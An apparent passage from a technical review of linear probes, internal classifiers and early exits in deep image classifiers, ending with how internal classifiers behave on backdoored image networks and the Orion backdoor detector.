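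Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, go further and say that "just as many networks do not abide by it". They used a similar measure, the logarithm of the ratio of total within-class variance to total between-class variance, and varied the network's nonlinearity and the randomness of its training. To vary the nonlinearity, they replaced ReLU with a version that multiplies negative numbers by a slope between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero; a slope of 1 makes the layer linear. They increased the randomness with wrong labels, a higher learning rate, smaller batches or dropout (switching off random units at each step).

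The same seven-layer network trained on handwritten digits could show any of three patterns. The deep layers did most of the separating when nonlinearity was strong and noise was low, and the shallow layers did when nonlinearity was weak and noise was high. Between these extremes, the layers contributed equally, and test accuracy was highest.

Shi and colleagues reproduce this with a chain of blocks joined by springs and pulled from one end. The stretch of each spring stands for the separation that one layer achieves, friction under the blocks stands for nonlinearity, and random shaking stands for noise in the training. Without shaking, each spring stretches further than the one before it by

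d_(l+1) − d_l = μ / k

where μ is the friction against the pull and k the stiffness of the springs. Friction uses up part of the pull at every block, so the springs furthest from the hand, which correspond to the shallow layers, stretch least. Shaking loosens the blocks and evens out the load. The model describes the pattern and does not derive it from the workings of a real network, but the experiments stand without it. They mean that a shallow layer's weak separation of the classes is partly a matter of training settings. Two networks of identical design can differ in how much of the class a simple classifier finds in the first few layers.

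### Where accuracy levels off

Probes often reach nearly full accuracy long before the network's last layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained fully connected, VGG and residual networks on small photographs and looked for the first layer at which a probe reached 95 percent of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers up to that point the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

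| Network (2023 results) | Training images | Layer reaching 95% of final accuracy | Layer reaching 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |

In a VGG-19 trained on ten classes, a linear classifier fitted to the seventh layer thus achieves most of the network's final accuracy. In fully connected networks of different depths, the tunnel always began at the fourth layer, so extra layers lengthened the tunnel but not the extractor. Training on fewer classes also tended to lengthen the tunnel. When ResNet-34 was trained on half the classes of CINIC-10, a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10, the tunnel began at layer 9, compared with layer 17 when it was trained on all of them.

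This fits Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50 figures. With 1,000 classes, the probe on block 15 reached only 88 percent of the accuracy of the probe on block 16, so the network has no tunnel by the 95 percent criterion. The probes took pooled features as input, which may exaggerate the difference a little. The backdoor experiments mostly use small images and few classes, the conditions in which tunnels are long, so high accuracy in the middle of those networks is unsurprising.

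A flat accuracy curve can be consistent with a law by which every layer makes equal progress, because accuracy counts only which side of a boundary an image falls on. D still drops when images already on the right side move closer to their class average. In the tunnel of VGG-19, images of the same class drew together and the class averages moved apart, while the probes' accuracy barely rose. The number of independent directions in which the features varied fell to about the number of classes.

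This compression removes information that other tasks need. Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted new probes to tell apart ten CIFAR-100 classes that the networks had never seen. In most cases, accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and declined from there to the output. This agrees with practitioners' earlier observation that middle layers often work better than the last one when a network is reused for a new task.

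Another of their experiments tests more directly what a layer retains. They trained a VGG-19 on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five, after which its accuracy on the first five had dropped from 92 percent to about 51. They then refitted a linear classifier for the first five classes. It reached 56.1 percent at the end of the network, with the tunnel from the first round put back in, and 74.4 percent directly on the extractor's output. So the middle layers still held information about the first five classes that the network no longer used, and a linear classifier could recover little of it after the tunnel.

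These results come from supervised training on small photographs, and Masarczyk and colleagues leave open whether they hold for other kinds of training. They also noticed that residual networks have shorter tunnels than plain ones, and suspected that this is due to the connections that carry each block's input forward.

### When accuracy does not rise

Probe accuracy does not always rise with depth. In 2016, Alain and Bengio deliberately built a network with 128 fully connected layers, far more than handwritten digits require, and an extra connection that carried the input past the first 64. The network learned to classify the digits, but the probes showed that it used only its second half. The bypassed layers still produced outputs, but no useful signal came through them.

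The learning rule also affects how accuracy changes with depth. *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* (2023) trained deep networks with a rule that has a Hebbian part, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, a predictive part and a decorrelating part. The accuracy of a linear readout improved with depth and then levelled off, much as it does after ordinary training. It did not follow this pattern when any of the three parts was switched off.

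The clearest recent case comes from logic gate networks, in which each unit computes one bit from two others, using an operation such as AND or OR that is chosen during training. In the standard design, each unit takes both inputs from random units in the previous layer. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a design in which one input comes from the same unit in the previous layer and the other from the original image. The researchers trained 100-layer versions of both on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, froze them, and fitted probes to the input and to seven layers between the first and the last.

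Under random wiring, probe accuracy improved little after the early layers and then slowly declined, while in the other design it rose through to the last layer. The networks' own accuracy followed the same pattern. All the layers of a network have the same width, so every probe after the input received the same number of features, and these results are not affected by the unequal pooling that complicates the ResNet-50 figures.

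| CIFAR-10 accuracy, 12,000 units per layer | 4 layers | 50 layers | 150 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random wiring | 50.6% | 50.2% | 47.9% |
| One input from the image | 53.6% | 56.1% | 56.5% |

An and colleagues trace the difference to the learning signal. With random wiring, almost every early unit affects almost every output, and the corrections from different outputs fade or cancel out. In the other design, each unit belongs to a single chain that leads to one output. After training, 88.4 percent of the units in one such network copied the bit from the previous layer, and 11.4 percent combined it with a bit of the image.

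Another, simpler difference is whether later layers can read the image directly. The data processing inequality assumes that each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so a layer that also reads the image can recover information that earlier layers lost. The randomly wired network has no such layers, and 100 layers of two-bit operations can permanently lose a lot of information. The deep layers of ordinary convolutional classifiers also have no direct access to the image. Their probe accuracy rises because training arranges the features well, and depth alone does not guarantee that rise.

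### What a probe can read and what the network uses

A probe is a trained classifier, so part of its success may come from its own training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) replaces the thermometer comparison with one to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to separate the probe's contribution from that of the representation it reads.

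Their case was ELMo, a language network of the time. The real task was to name the part of speech of each word in a sentence, out of 45. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. Nothing about grammar helps with this. A probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then define

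selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe and layer of ELMo (2019 results) | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probe with a hidden layer was not meaningfully better at grammar but was far better at memorising, which is a good argument for linear probes. More troubling, accuracy and selectivity rank the layers differently. Layer 1 represents parts of speech slightly better than layer 2 by accuracy, but layer 2 is clearly ahead by selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 makes it easier to tell which word is which, and that the probe's accuracy benefits from this. A curve of probe accuracy against depth can therefore reflect both how well each layer represents the property and how easily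 a probe can get the answer some other way.

Control tasks have their own weakness, because they assume that a network's features can't contain a random labelling and so attribute any success to the probe. Features that identify each word contain everything needed to look up its label, even a random one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption. Its own method scored 74.5 percent on a control task of this kind, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite.

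Researchers still use the method and adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on the hidden states of language models at successive positions in a chain of reasoning. Position alone partly predicts success, so one of the paper's controls shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes outperform this control.

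Memorising is less of a danger with photographs than with sentences. Most words in the test sentences had occurred in training, whereas the test photographs are new, so memorising the training images would not help a probe classify the test ones. But a probe with hidden layers can still do some of the network's computation itself. It could solve the toy example with two numbers per image from the raw input, which no linear probe can. Any result about shallow layers therefore depends on how simple the attached classifier is.

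Selectivity does not, however, measure whether the network relies on the information a probe reads. In Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network, a probe could identify the digit from the random layers with an error of 2 percent, but the network's own output layer, also random, could do no better than chance.

Finding out what a network relies on requires changing the network, as Jastrzębski and colleagues did when they removed blocks. Masarczyk and colleagues reset the weights in VGG-19's tunnel to their values from before training, and the network's accuracy dropped sharply. This would be hard to predict from probes, which show almost no gain across the tunnel, and the tunnel's weights also change little during training. The reset did not touch the first seven layers, so a probe on layer 7 would have been exactly as accurate as before.

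## Internal classifiers and early exits on ordinary images

Linear probes are used only for measurement, but an internal classifier can also supply the network's answer. When a classifier halfway through the network already gives the right label, the remaining layers use computing power without improving the answer, and sometimes they change it to a wrong one. Both happen often with ordinary images, though how often depends on how difficult the images are and whether the backbone stayed frozen while the classifiers trained.

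### From training aids to early answers

Researchers first attached classifiers to hidden layers to train deep networks better. The correction signal passes backward from the output through every later layer before it reaches a shallow one, so it can become very weak. A classifier in the middle of the network provides a signal that passes through fewer layers. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) describes GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google with two such classifiers in its middle layers. Training added their losses to the main loss with a weight of 0.3, and the finished network ran without them.

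*Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) describes deeply supervised nets, another design of the time, in which every hidden layer had its own classifier and training minimised the sum of the final loss and these classifiers' "companion" losses. *The Shallow End* (2016) adds that, to avoid overfitting, the designers dropped the companion losses after a number of passes through the data.

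*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) found only a modest benefit from the extra classifiers. Networks with and without them learned at virtually the same rate until both had reached high accuracy. The network with extra classifiers became slightly more accurate only near the end of training. Removing the lower of GoogLeNet's two extra classifiers did no harm. The paper argues that the classifiers mainly reduce overfitting.

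BranchyNet, first presented in 2016, keeps its extra classifiers after training and uses their answers. Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, train all the exits together by minimising a weighted sum of their losses. At each exit, the network computes the entropy of the predicted probabilities y_c:

−Σ y_c log y_c

The entropy is zero when one class has probability 1, and highest when all classes are equally likely. If the entropy is below the exit's threshold, the network outputs the predicted label and stops. For LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, the threshold was 0.025. A prediction of 0.997 for one digit and 0.003 for another has an entropy of about 0.02 (using natural logarithms), so the network stopped at this exit only when one digit had nearly all the probability.

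| Network (2017 results) | Images | Share answered at each exit | Accuracy without and with exits | Speed-up on a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | handwritten digits | 94.3%, 5.6% | 99.20%, 99.25% | 5.4 times |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 65.6%, 25.2%, 9.2% | 78.38%, 79.19% | 1.5 times |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 41.5%, 13.8%, 44.7% | 80.70%, 79.17% | 1.9 times |

The first exit of the ResNet comes after only the second of its 109 convolutional layers, yet 41.5 percent of the images exited there. This is weaker evidence about shallow layers than it seems, because the exit had three convolutional layers of its own, which did much of the processing, and joint training had adjusted the two shared layers to suit the exit. The network also performed poorly for its size. In experiments by Kaya and colleagues, a ResNet-56, with about half the layers, reached 91.9 percent accuracy on the same images.

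### Whether early classifiers harm the last one

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) argue in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification* that ordinary architectures are badly suited to early exits. A classifier needs coarse features that summarise large parts of the image, but an ordinary network produces these only after shrinking its feature maps several times. Early classifiers may also interfere with later ones. When training includes an early classifier's loss, the shallow layers adapt to that classifier and may discard details that the deeper layers need.

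To test this, they added a single classifier at one of six positions in a ResNet and trained it together with the final one on CIFAR-100, giving both losses equal weight. The added classifier was more accurate at deeper positions, with the biggest gains just after the feature maps shrank. The final classifier lost up to 7 percent of its accuracy compared with the same network without the added classifier, and it lost more when the added classifier was placed earlier. A DenseNet lost much less accuracy. Each of its layers also receives the outputs of the layers before it, so a later layer has access to an early layer's input and can recover what that layer discarded. The logic gate networks of the previous section benefited from direct access to the image for the same reason.

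Huang, Chen and colleagues' own design, MSDNet, has dense connections and computes feature maps at several resolutions from the first layer on. Its classifiers use only the coarsest maps. In 2017 it reached about 75 percent accuracy on ImageNet with an average of 1.7 billion operations per image, about 6 points more than a ResNet using the same amount of computation.

Other researchers have found less harm, or none. When Kaya and colleagues trained ordinary networks jointly with six internal classifiers, accuracy often improved. In a VGG-16 trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 photographs, the sixth internal classifier reached 63.1 percent, compared with 58.6 percent for the original network's final classifier.

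The weights on the losses probably explain part of the disagreement. Kaya and colleagues start with almost no weight on the internal classifiers, because training is unstable at first, and end with less weight on the early ones, which have fewer layers before them. *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* tested this schedule on a jointly trained ResNet-50. The schedule raised accuracy by 0.94 points at the full computing budget and lowered it by 3.75 points at a quarter of the budget, so it mostly helped the deep exits and hurt the shallow ones. The effect of the weights varies between networks. Teerapittayanon and colleagues found that more weight on the early exits improved the later ones, while *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) warns that simple classifiers on hidden layers can lower the accuracy of very deep networks.

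### A frozen VGG-16, classifier by classifier

Freezing the backbone avoids this trade-off, and the internal classifiers then show how well the class can be read at each depth after ordinary training. Kaya and colleagues introduced the term overthinking for cases where an internal classifier already gives the right label. Overthinking is wasteful when the later layers only confirm that label, and destructive when the final label is wrong.

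Shrinking the feature maps to 4 × 4 keeps the internal classifiers small. Adding them then makes a network at most about 3 times as large, instead of up to 18 times. VGG-16 grew from 21.2 to 26.8 million parameters, with almost no increase in computation. Training the classifiers on an already trained network took 25 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the network itself.

In the 2018 case study, a VGG-16 with 59 percent accuracy on Tiny ImageNet had six internal classifiers, placed at points between 15 and 90 percent of the way through its computation. Based on the number of multiplications in each layer, these points are at roughly the 2nd, 4th, 6th, 7th, 9th and 10th of the network's 13 convolutions. The table groups the test images by the first classifier that labelled them correctly.

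| Classifier | Share of the computation | Images first labelled correctly here | Of these, images the final classifier gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 24% | 3% |
| 2 | 30% | 15% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 14% | 3% |
| 4 | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| 5 | 75% | 8% | 3% |
| 6 | 90% | 4% | 1% |
| Final | 100% | 4% | none |

(All percentages of images are shares of the whole test set. No classifier labelled the remaining 25 percent correctly.)

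The first classifier was right for 24 percent of the images, against 0.5 percent by chance. If it sits after the second convolution, each of its inputs comes from features that cover only 5 × 5 pixels, pooled over a sixteenth of the image. So for about a quarter of the images, small patterns of edge and colour and their rough positions were enough to identify the class. In Kaya and colleagues' examples of Persian cats and golden retrievers, the early classifiers recognised typical views, while photographs in which the animal was partly hidden or zoomed out needed deeper classifiers.

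Suppose the network could stop at the first correct answer. Its average cost would be

0.24 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.14 × 0.45 + 0.06 × 0.60 + 0.08 × 0.75 + 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.29 × 1 ≈ 0.57

or 57 percent of the full computation. The last term covers the 29 percent of images that run through the whole network, of which it classifies 4 points' worth correctly. The fourth column of the table adds up to 16 percent. These are images that some internal classifier labelled correctly and the final one did not. Added to the final accuracy of 59 percent, they give 75 percent, which Kaya and colleagues call the cumulative accuracy.

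The table also shows that a correct label readable in the shallowest layers usually survives to the output. The final classifier misclassified about one in eight of the images that the first classifier got right, compared with more than one in four of those that a later internal classifier was the first to get right.

On easier tasks, even more images don't need the whole network. At least one internal classifier correctly labelled 95 percent of images on CIFAR-10, 81 percent on CIFAR-100 and 69 percent on Tiny ImageNet. Stopping at the first correct answer would have cut computation by 73, 55 and 40 percent. These cumulative accuracies exceeded the networks' final accuracies by 4, 13 and 14 points, so the gap was larger on the harder tasks. Kaya and colleagues also class backdoors as a form of destructive overthinking.

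### What cumulative accuracy overstates

Some of the 16 points may reflect lucky guesses rather than knowledge that the network had and then lost. Suppose a photograph looks equally like a wolf and a husky, and each of the seven classifiers picks one of the two at random. The final classifier is wrong half the time, but at least one of the seven is right in 127 cases out of 128. Real classifiers in one network tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect will be smaller in practice. Still, the cumulative accuracy counts every lucky guess as correct, and it cannot fall as researchers add classifiers.

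Kaya and colleagues suggest that some of the losses occur because later layers pick up fine details that are irrelevant to the class. They found 46 images, out of 10,000, that only the first classifier labelled correctly. For several of these, they computed heat maps of the regions that most influenced each prediction. In a picture of a banana, the first classifier relied on the general shape, while the final one relied on the exposed tip and predicted "ice cream".

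That is plausible for the banana, but luck could account for many of the 46. The other six classifiers all failed on about 2,500 images, and a classifier that chose among the 200 classes at random would be right on 12 or 13 of them. One that could narrow the choice to a few similar classes would be right far more often.

Choosing the ideal exit for an image also requires its true label, which isn't available when a network is in use. Without the label, we can't tell whether the first classifier's answer is one of the 24 percent that are correct.

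### Exits based on confidence

Kaya and colleagues use a classifier's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any class, to decide when the network should stop. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the first classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.55. The image continues to the second classifier, and if that one gives "cat" 0.86, the network stops there. If no classifier reaches the threshold, including the last, the network outputs the most confident prediction from any of them. A lower threshold reduces computation further, and they use a small set of unlabelled images to choose a threshold that gives the desired average amount of computation.

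The table gives the accuracy of two of the four networks when early exits limit the average computation to 50 or 75 percent of the original.

| Network and images (2018 results) | Original accuracy | Frozen, 50% cost | Frozen, 75% cost | Joint, 50% cost | Joint, 75% cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 93.4 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 84.5 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 92.1 |
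| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 70.9 | 68.9 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 74.3 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 68.8 | 61.2 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 70.8 |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 58.6 | 44.2 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 63.1 |
| ResNet-56, Tiny ImageNet | 53.9 | 37.6 | 49.2 | 39.1 | 52.8 |

With half the computation, a frozen VGG-16 loses almost no accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a frozen ResNet-56 loses more than 7 points. This fits what Masarczyk and colleagues observed, that accuracy levels off later in residual networks than in plain ones. On Tiny ImageNet, the frozen VGG-16 needed about three quarters of its computation to match its original accuracy. The ideal exits would have given 75 percent accuracy with 57 percent of the computation.

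Even with no limit on computation, confidence-based exits raised the accuracy of this frozen VGG-16 only from 58.6 to 60.4 percent, recovering fewer than 2 of the 16 points. The correct early answers that later layers overturn have an average confidence of about 0.3, against about 0.6 for other correct answers. A threshold high enough to stop wrong answers also keeps most of these images from exiting early, and later layers then misclassify them.

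The choice of confidence measure matters little. *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* reports that a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 reached 41.7 percent accuracy at a quarter of the computation when exits used the highest probability, and 41.5 percent when they used entropy. Patience-based exits, one of the types listed in *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP*, reached only 28.9 percent with the same amount of computation. They wait until several classifiers agree, which uses up a small computing budget quickly.

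Disagreement among the classifiers is useful for another purpose, predicting errors. Kaya and colleagues add up the differences between the final probabilities F_final(x) and those of each internal classifier F_i(x):

confusion(x) = Σ_i ‖F_final(x) − F_i(x)‖₁

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over all classes. If the final classifier gives two classes probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and an internal classifier gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the internal classifier contributes 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. On VGG-16, only 5.5 percent of the misclassified images had less confusion than the average correctly classified image, but 24 percent had higher confidence at the final classifier than the average correctly classified image. The internal predictions therefore provide information about reliability that the final probability doesn't. A high confusion score indicates that the final label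 is doubtful, but it doesn't identify which of the earlier labels was right.

### How joint training changes the shallow layers

Training the internal classifiers jointly with the network gives much better early exits than training them on a frozen network, because each classifier's loss then updates all the layers below it. The first layers have to learn features that separate the classes for a classifier right above them, in addition to preparing features for later layers.

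*How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?*, a 2025 conference paper, shows how large the effect can be. It compares frozen and joint training with a "mixed" regime, in which the backbone first trains alone and then continues together with the classifiers. Teerapittayanon and colleagues had trained BranchyNet in the same two steps, and starting from the weights of a trained network gained them several points of accuracy. The columns show accuracy when exits limit the average computation to a given share of the backbone's.

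| Network and images | Training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | frozen | 52.6 | 67.6 | 73.5 | 73.8 |
| | joint | 62.8 | 72.8 | 74.3 | 74.2 |
| | mixed | 62.2 | 73.8 | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | frozen | 38.5 | 49.3 | 60.5 | 65.7 |
| | joint | 53.0 | 62.2 | 65.1 | 65.0 |
| | mixed | 52.9 | 63.3 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Small vision transformer, ImageNet | frozen | 10.2 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 78.4 |
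| | joint | 50.1 | 74.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| | mixed | 49.5 | 75.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 |

At a quarter of the computation, the transformer's accuracy on ImageNet was 10 percent with a frozen backbone and 50 percent with joint training. The architecture and the images were the same, so ordinary training had not put the shallow features in a form that a small classifier could use. Accurate early exits in a jointly trained network are therefore weak evidence about a network trained in the ordinary way.

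For a fast network, mixed training is now the best of the three methods in most of these tests. With it, the ResNet-34 matched the frozen version's full accuracy using half the computation, and the transformer came within about 0.1 points using three quarters. Joint training remains competitive when computation is most limited, but it takes the longest to train. On Tiny ImageNet, a ResNet-50 needed an average of 523 passes through the data for frozen training, 1,166 for mixed and 1,610 for joint.

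The paper also examines the backbones. In one test on a ResNet-20, the researchers matched up equivalent units in two trained networks, then gradually changed the weights of one network into those of the other. The loss stayed low all the way between the frozen and mixed versions, so training had found similar solutions. The jointly trained network lay in a separate low-loss region. Estimates of mutual information between the image and each layer were higher in the early layers of multi-exit networks than in those of an ordinary backbone, and lower in the last layers. These estimates are rough (some rise with depth, which the data processing inequality rules out), but they are consistent with the accuracies.

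The size of the classifiers also affects accuracy. With a frozen transformer on Tiny ImageNet, replacing the one-layer classifiers with larger two-layer ones raised accuracy at a quarter of the budget from 26.4 to 34.0 percent. With mixed training, larger classifiers barely raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, presumably because the backbone had already adapted to small ones. The 24 percent at the first classifier of VGG-16 is thus a lower bound on the accuracy possible from the output of its second convolution. A more powerful classifier would probably score higher, partly because it would do more of the processing itself.

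### Predictions that worsen with depth

In jointly trained residual networks, accuracy on the training images has to level off after a limited number of exits, at least under certain assumptions. Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits*, prove this by treating the layers as successive steps of a process that training steers towards a low loss. They assume that some network of unlimited depth exists whose loss at exit k is at most βρ^k, with ρ below 1, so that it shrinks by a constant factor per block. If γ is the weight of each internal loss, and training gets within δ of the lowest possible total, the total loss is at most

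J = γβ / (1 − ρ) + β + δ

however many blocks the network has. Each exit with a loss above some level ε adds more than γε to that total, apart from the last one, whose loss has a weight of 1. At most J / (γε) exits can therefore be above the level. With β = 2, ρ = 0.8, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0, for example, J is 7, and at most 28 exits can have a loss above 0.5, whether the network has 50 blocks or 500.

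Their experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. In networks of 18, 36 and 54 residual blocks, exit accuracy rose steeply and levelled off within 30 blocks. The proof covers only training images, but accuracy on test images followed a similar curve, about 7 percentage points lower.

The loss on test images, by contrast, fell at first and then rose, and it wasn't lowest at the last layer in any of the networks. The rise came from misclassified images, as confidence in their wrong labels increased with depth. Suppose the probability of "cat" for an image of a cat is 0.2 at one exit and 0.01 at a later one, and "dog" has the highest probability at both. The loss is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, so it grows from 1.6 to 4.6, while the accuracy doesn't change. A rising loss in deep layers therefore doesn't prove that they overturn correct answers.

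Overconfidence that grows with depth matters for early exits, because confidence at a deep exit may be high even when the answer is wrong. Püttschneider and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why destructive overthinking occurs mainly at the first exits. However, their result comes from joint training and may not hold for a frozen network like the one in the VGG-16 study.

### Prediction depth

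Kaya and colleagues define overthinking by the first correct answer, even if the next classifier contradicts it. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, use a stricter measure that doesn't require the image's true label. At the input and at various layers, they find the 30 training images whose features are closest to the image's and take their most common label. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this label matches the network's final label at every layer checked, through the last.

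Prediction depth measures when the network's answer becomes stable, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose the network's final label is "cat", and the votes from the input onwards are dog, cat, dog, cat, cat. Counting the input as layer 0, the prediction depth is 3, because the vote at layer 2 still differs from the final label. If the image shows a cat, an ideal exit would stop at layer 1, where the vote is first correct. If the image shows a dog, an ideal exit would stop at the input, but the prediction depth is still 3.

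In 2021, Baldock and colleagues computed prediction depth for a ResNet-18, a VGG-16 and a fully connected network on four sets of small images. The average depth was lowest for pictures of clothing, followed by house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and most people would rank their difficulty in the same order. Images with a low prediction depth were mostly typical members of their class, and the ranking was similar across architectures and repeated training runs. To relate depth to accuracy, they trained 250 networks, each on a random 90 percent of the images, and checked their predictions on the remaining 10 percent. Predictions that settled in early layers were more likely to be correct, and different networks agreed on them more often. Networks also typically learned images with a low prediction depth earlier in training.

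However, a high prediction depth can reflect how the network was trained as well as how difficult the image is. Baldock and colleagues replaced the usual loss with one that does not reward confident predictions, changed the optimiser and used a very small learning rate. Images of the same class then came together only in the last layers, so prediction depths were high. Because they made several changes at once, it is unclear which one mattered most. The measure is still in use, and *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) builds it into an interactive tool, using an approximate neighbour search to make it fast enough.

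Baldock and colleagues also found images on which a middle layer is more accurate than the whole network. They measured the prediction depth of each CIFAR-10 image when it was in the training set and when it was not, then selected the 100 images that most strongly combined a low depth in the first case with a high depth in the second. For these images, the neighbours' vote at layer 4 of a ResNet-18 was correct 98 percent of the time, while the network's final label was correct only 25 percent of the time.

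The way these images were selected makes this result more likely. A trained network nearly always reproduces the labels of its training images, so a low depth for an image in the training set means that the early layers already placed it among others of its true class. A high depth when the image is left out of training means that the final label settled late, often after a change. The 98 percent figure shows that such images exist, but it is little guide to how common they are, and selecting them requires knowing their labels.

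Another of the 2021 experiments is closer to a backdoor attack. Baldock and colleagues gave 40 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained VGG-16 networks until they had learned these labels too. In the earlier layers, the vote among a mislabelled image's neighbours increasingly favoured its original class. The vote switched to the label used in training only in the later layers. The shallow layers had grouped the images by what they showed, and the deep layers added the memorised labels. The copied photographs in a backdoor attack are also mislabelled training images, but they all share a visible pattern that the network can learn instead of memorising each image.

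## Internal classifiers on images that carry a trigger

Backdoored networks behave much like the networks that Baldock and colleagues trained on mislabelled images. Internal classifiers attached to a backdoored network usually predict the true class of a triggered image until past the middle of the network, and those attached to later layers predict the target class. The shallow layers may still encode the trigger clearly, because a classifier trained without triggered images could predict the true class even if they did.

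### A white square and the label "dog"

Kaya and colleagues examined a backdoored VGG-16 for CIFAR-10. The trigger was a small white square in the bottom right corner, and the target class was "dog". The network classified 92 percent of clean test images correctly and labelled 98 percent of triggered images "dog". They froze the network and attached six internal classifiers of the usual design.

| Classifier | Triggered images labelled correctly | The same, leaving out dogs (estimate) |
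|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 86% |
| 5 | 76% | 73% |
| 6 | 38% | 31% |
| Final | 12% | 2% |

About a tenth of CIFAR-10 images show dogs, so the label "dog" is correct for them with or without the square. This accounts for nearly all of the 12 percent in the last row. If 98 of 100 images are labelled "dog", the ten dog images are labelled correctly, and at most two others can be. The last column of the table excludes the dog images, on the assumption that every classifier labelled all of them correctly.

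The backdoor had little effect up to the fourth classifier, then became dominant within the last 40 percent of the network's computation. Geometry largely explains the small effect on the first classifiers. After two convolutions, a 5 × 5 square has altered only a 7 × 7 corner of each feature map. Each number the classifier receives summarises an 8 × 8 block, so the altered corner fits inside one block and the other 15 of the 16 numbers from each map are unchanged.

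That explanation no longer works at the fourth classifier, at roughly the seventh convolution. Units in the middle of the map there have receptive fields of 40 pixels, wider than the whole image, so the square can influence them. The architecture therefore did not guarantee the 87 percent, which depends on how this network was trained.

Early exits undo most of the attack. Kaya and colleagues let the network stop at the first classifier with a confidence of at least 0.8. This raised the share of triggered images labelled correctly from 12 to 84 percent and cut the share labelled "dog" from 98 to 17 percent. About 10 of those 17 points come from images that do show dogs, so the attack still succeeded on roughly 7 percent of the images.

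Early exits are much better at preventing errors on triggered images than on ordinary ones. The ordinary photographs that later layers get wrong after earlier layers got them right are mostly hard, so the early classifiers are usually not confident enough for the network to exit. A triggered image is usually an easy photograph with a square in the corner, so the early classifiers tend to be right and confident.

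### Six attacks and a few hundred clean images

Results from one network with one trigger are a narrow basis for a general claim. Huang and colleagues tested more attacks and built a detector, Orion, that uses the disagreement between early and late predictions. They assume the defender has obtained a trained network from an untrusted source, can read the outputs of its layers and has a small set of clean images. Most earlier detectors for this situation examine only the last feature map and rely on triggered images being separable from clean ones there. Some newer attacks train the network to remove that separation.

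The side nets sit at equally spaced layers and train only on clean images. The clean set is 1 percent the size of the training set: 500 images for CIFAR-10, about 390 for GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes) and 1,000 for Tiny ImageNet (five per class). The backbone is a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and a ResNet-56 for Tiny ImageNet.

| Attack | Trigger | Attack success rate, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
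|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | white 5 × 5 square in the corner | 97.9% | 91.3% |
| Blended | faint 5 × 5 patch, mixed into the image at 20% opacity | 85.9% | 90.9% |
| WaNet | slight warping of the whole image | 97.5% | 90.8% |
| IAD | a different pattern for every image, drawn by a second network | 99.4% | 93.6% |
| TaCT | 5 × 5 patch that works only on images of one source class | 94.4% | 92.2% |
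| Feature attack | faint change to the whole image that keeps its features close to those of clean images | 99.7% | 86.3% |

On Tiny ImageNet, the last three attacks hardly ever succeeded, so the results there cover only the first three.

WaNet, IAD and the Feature attack provide the most important evidence on whether shallow layers retain the input's original features. Their triggers spread over the whole image, so the geometric argument about corners does not apply. If shallow classifiers still fail to predict the target class, the reason must be what the layers compute.

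### Heat maps and accuracy by depth

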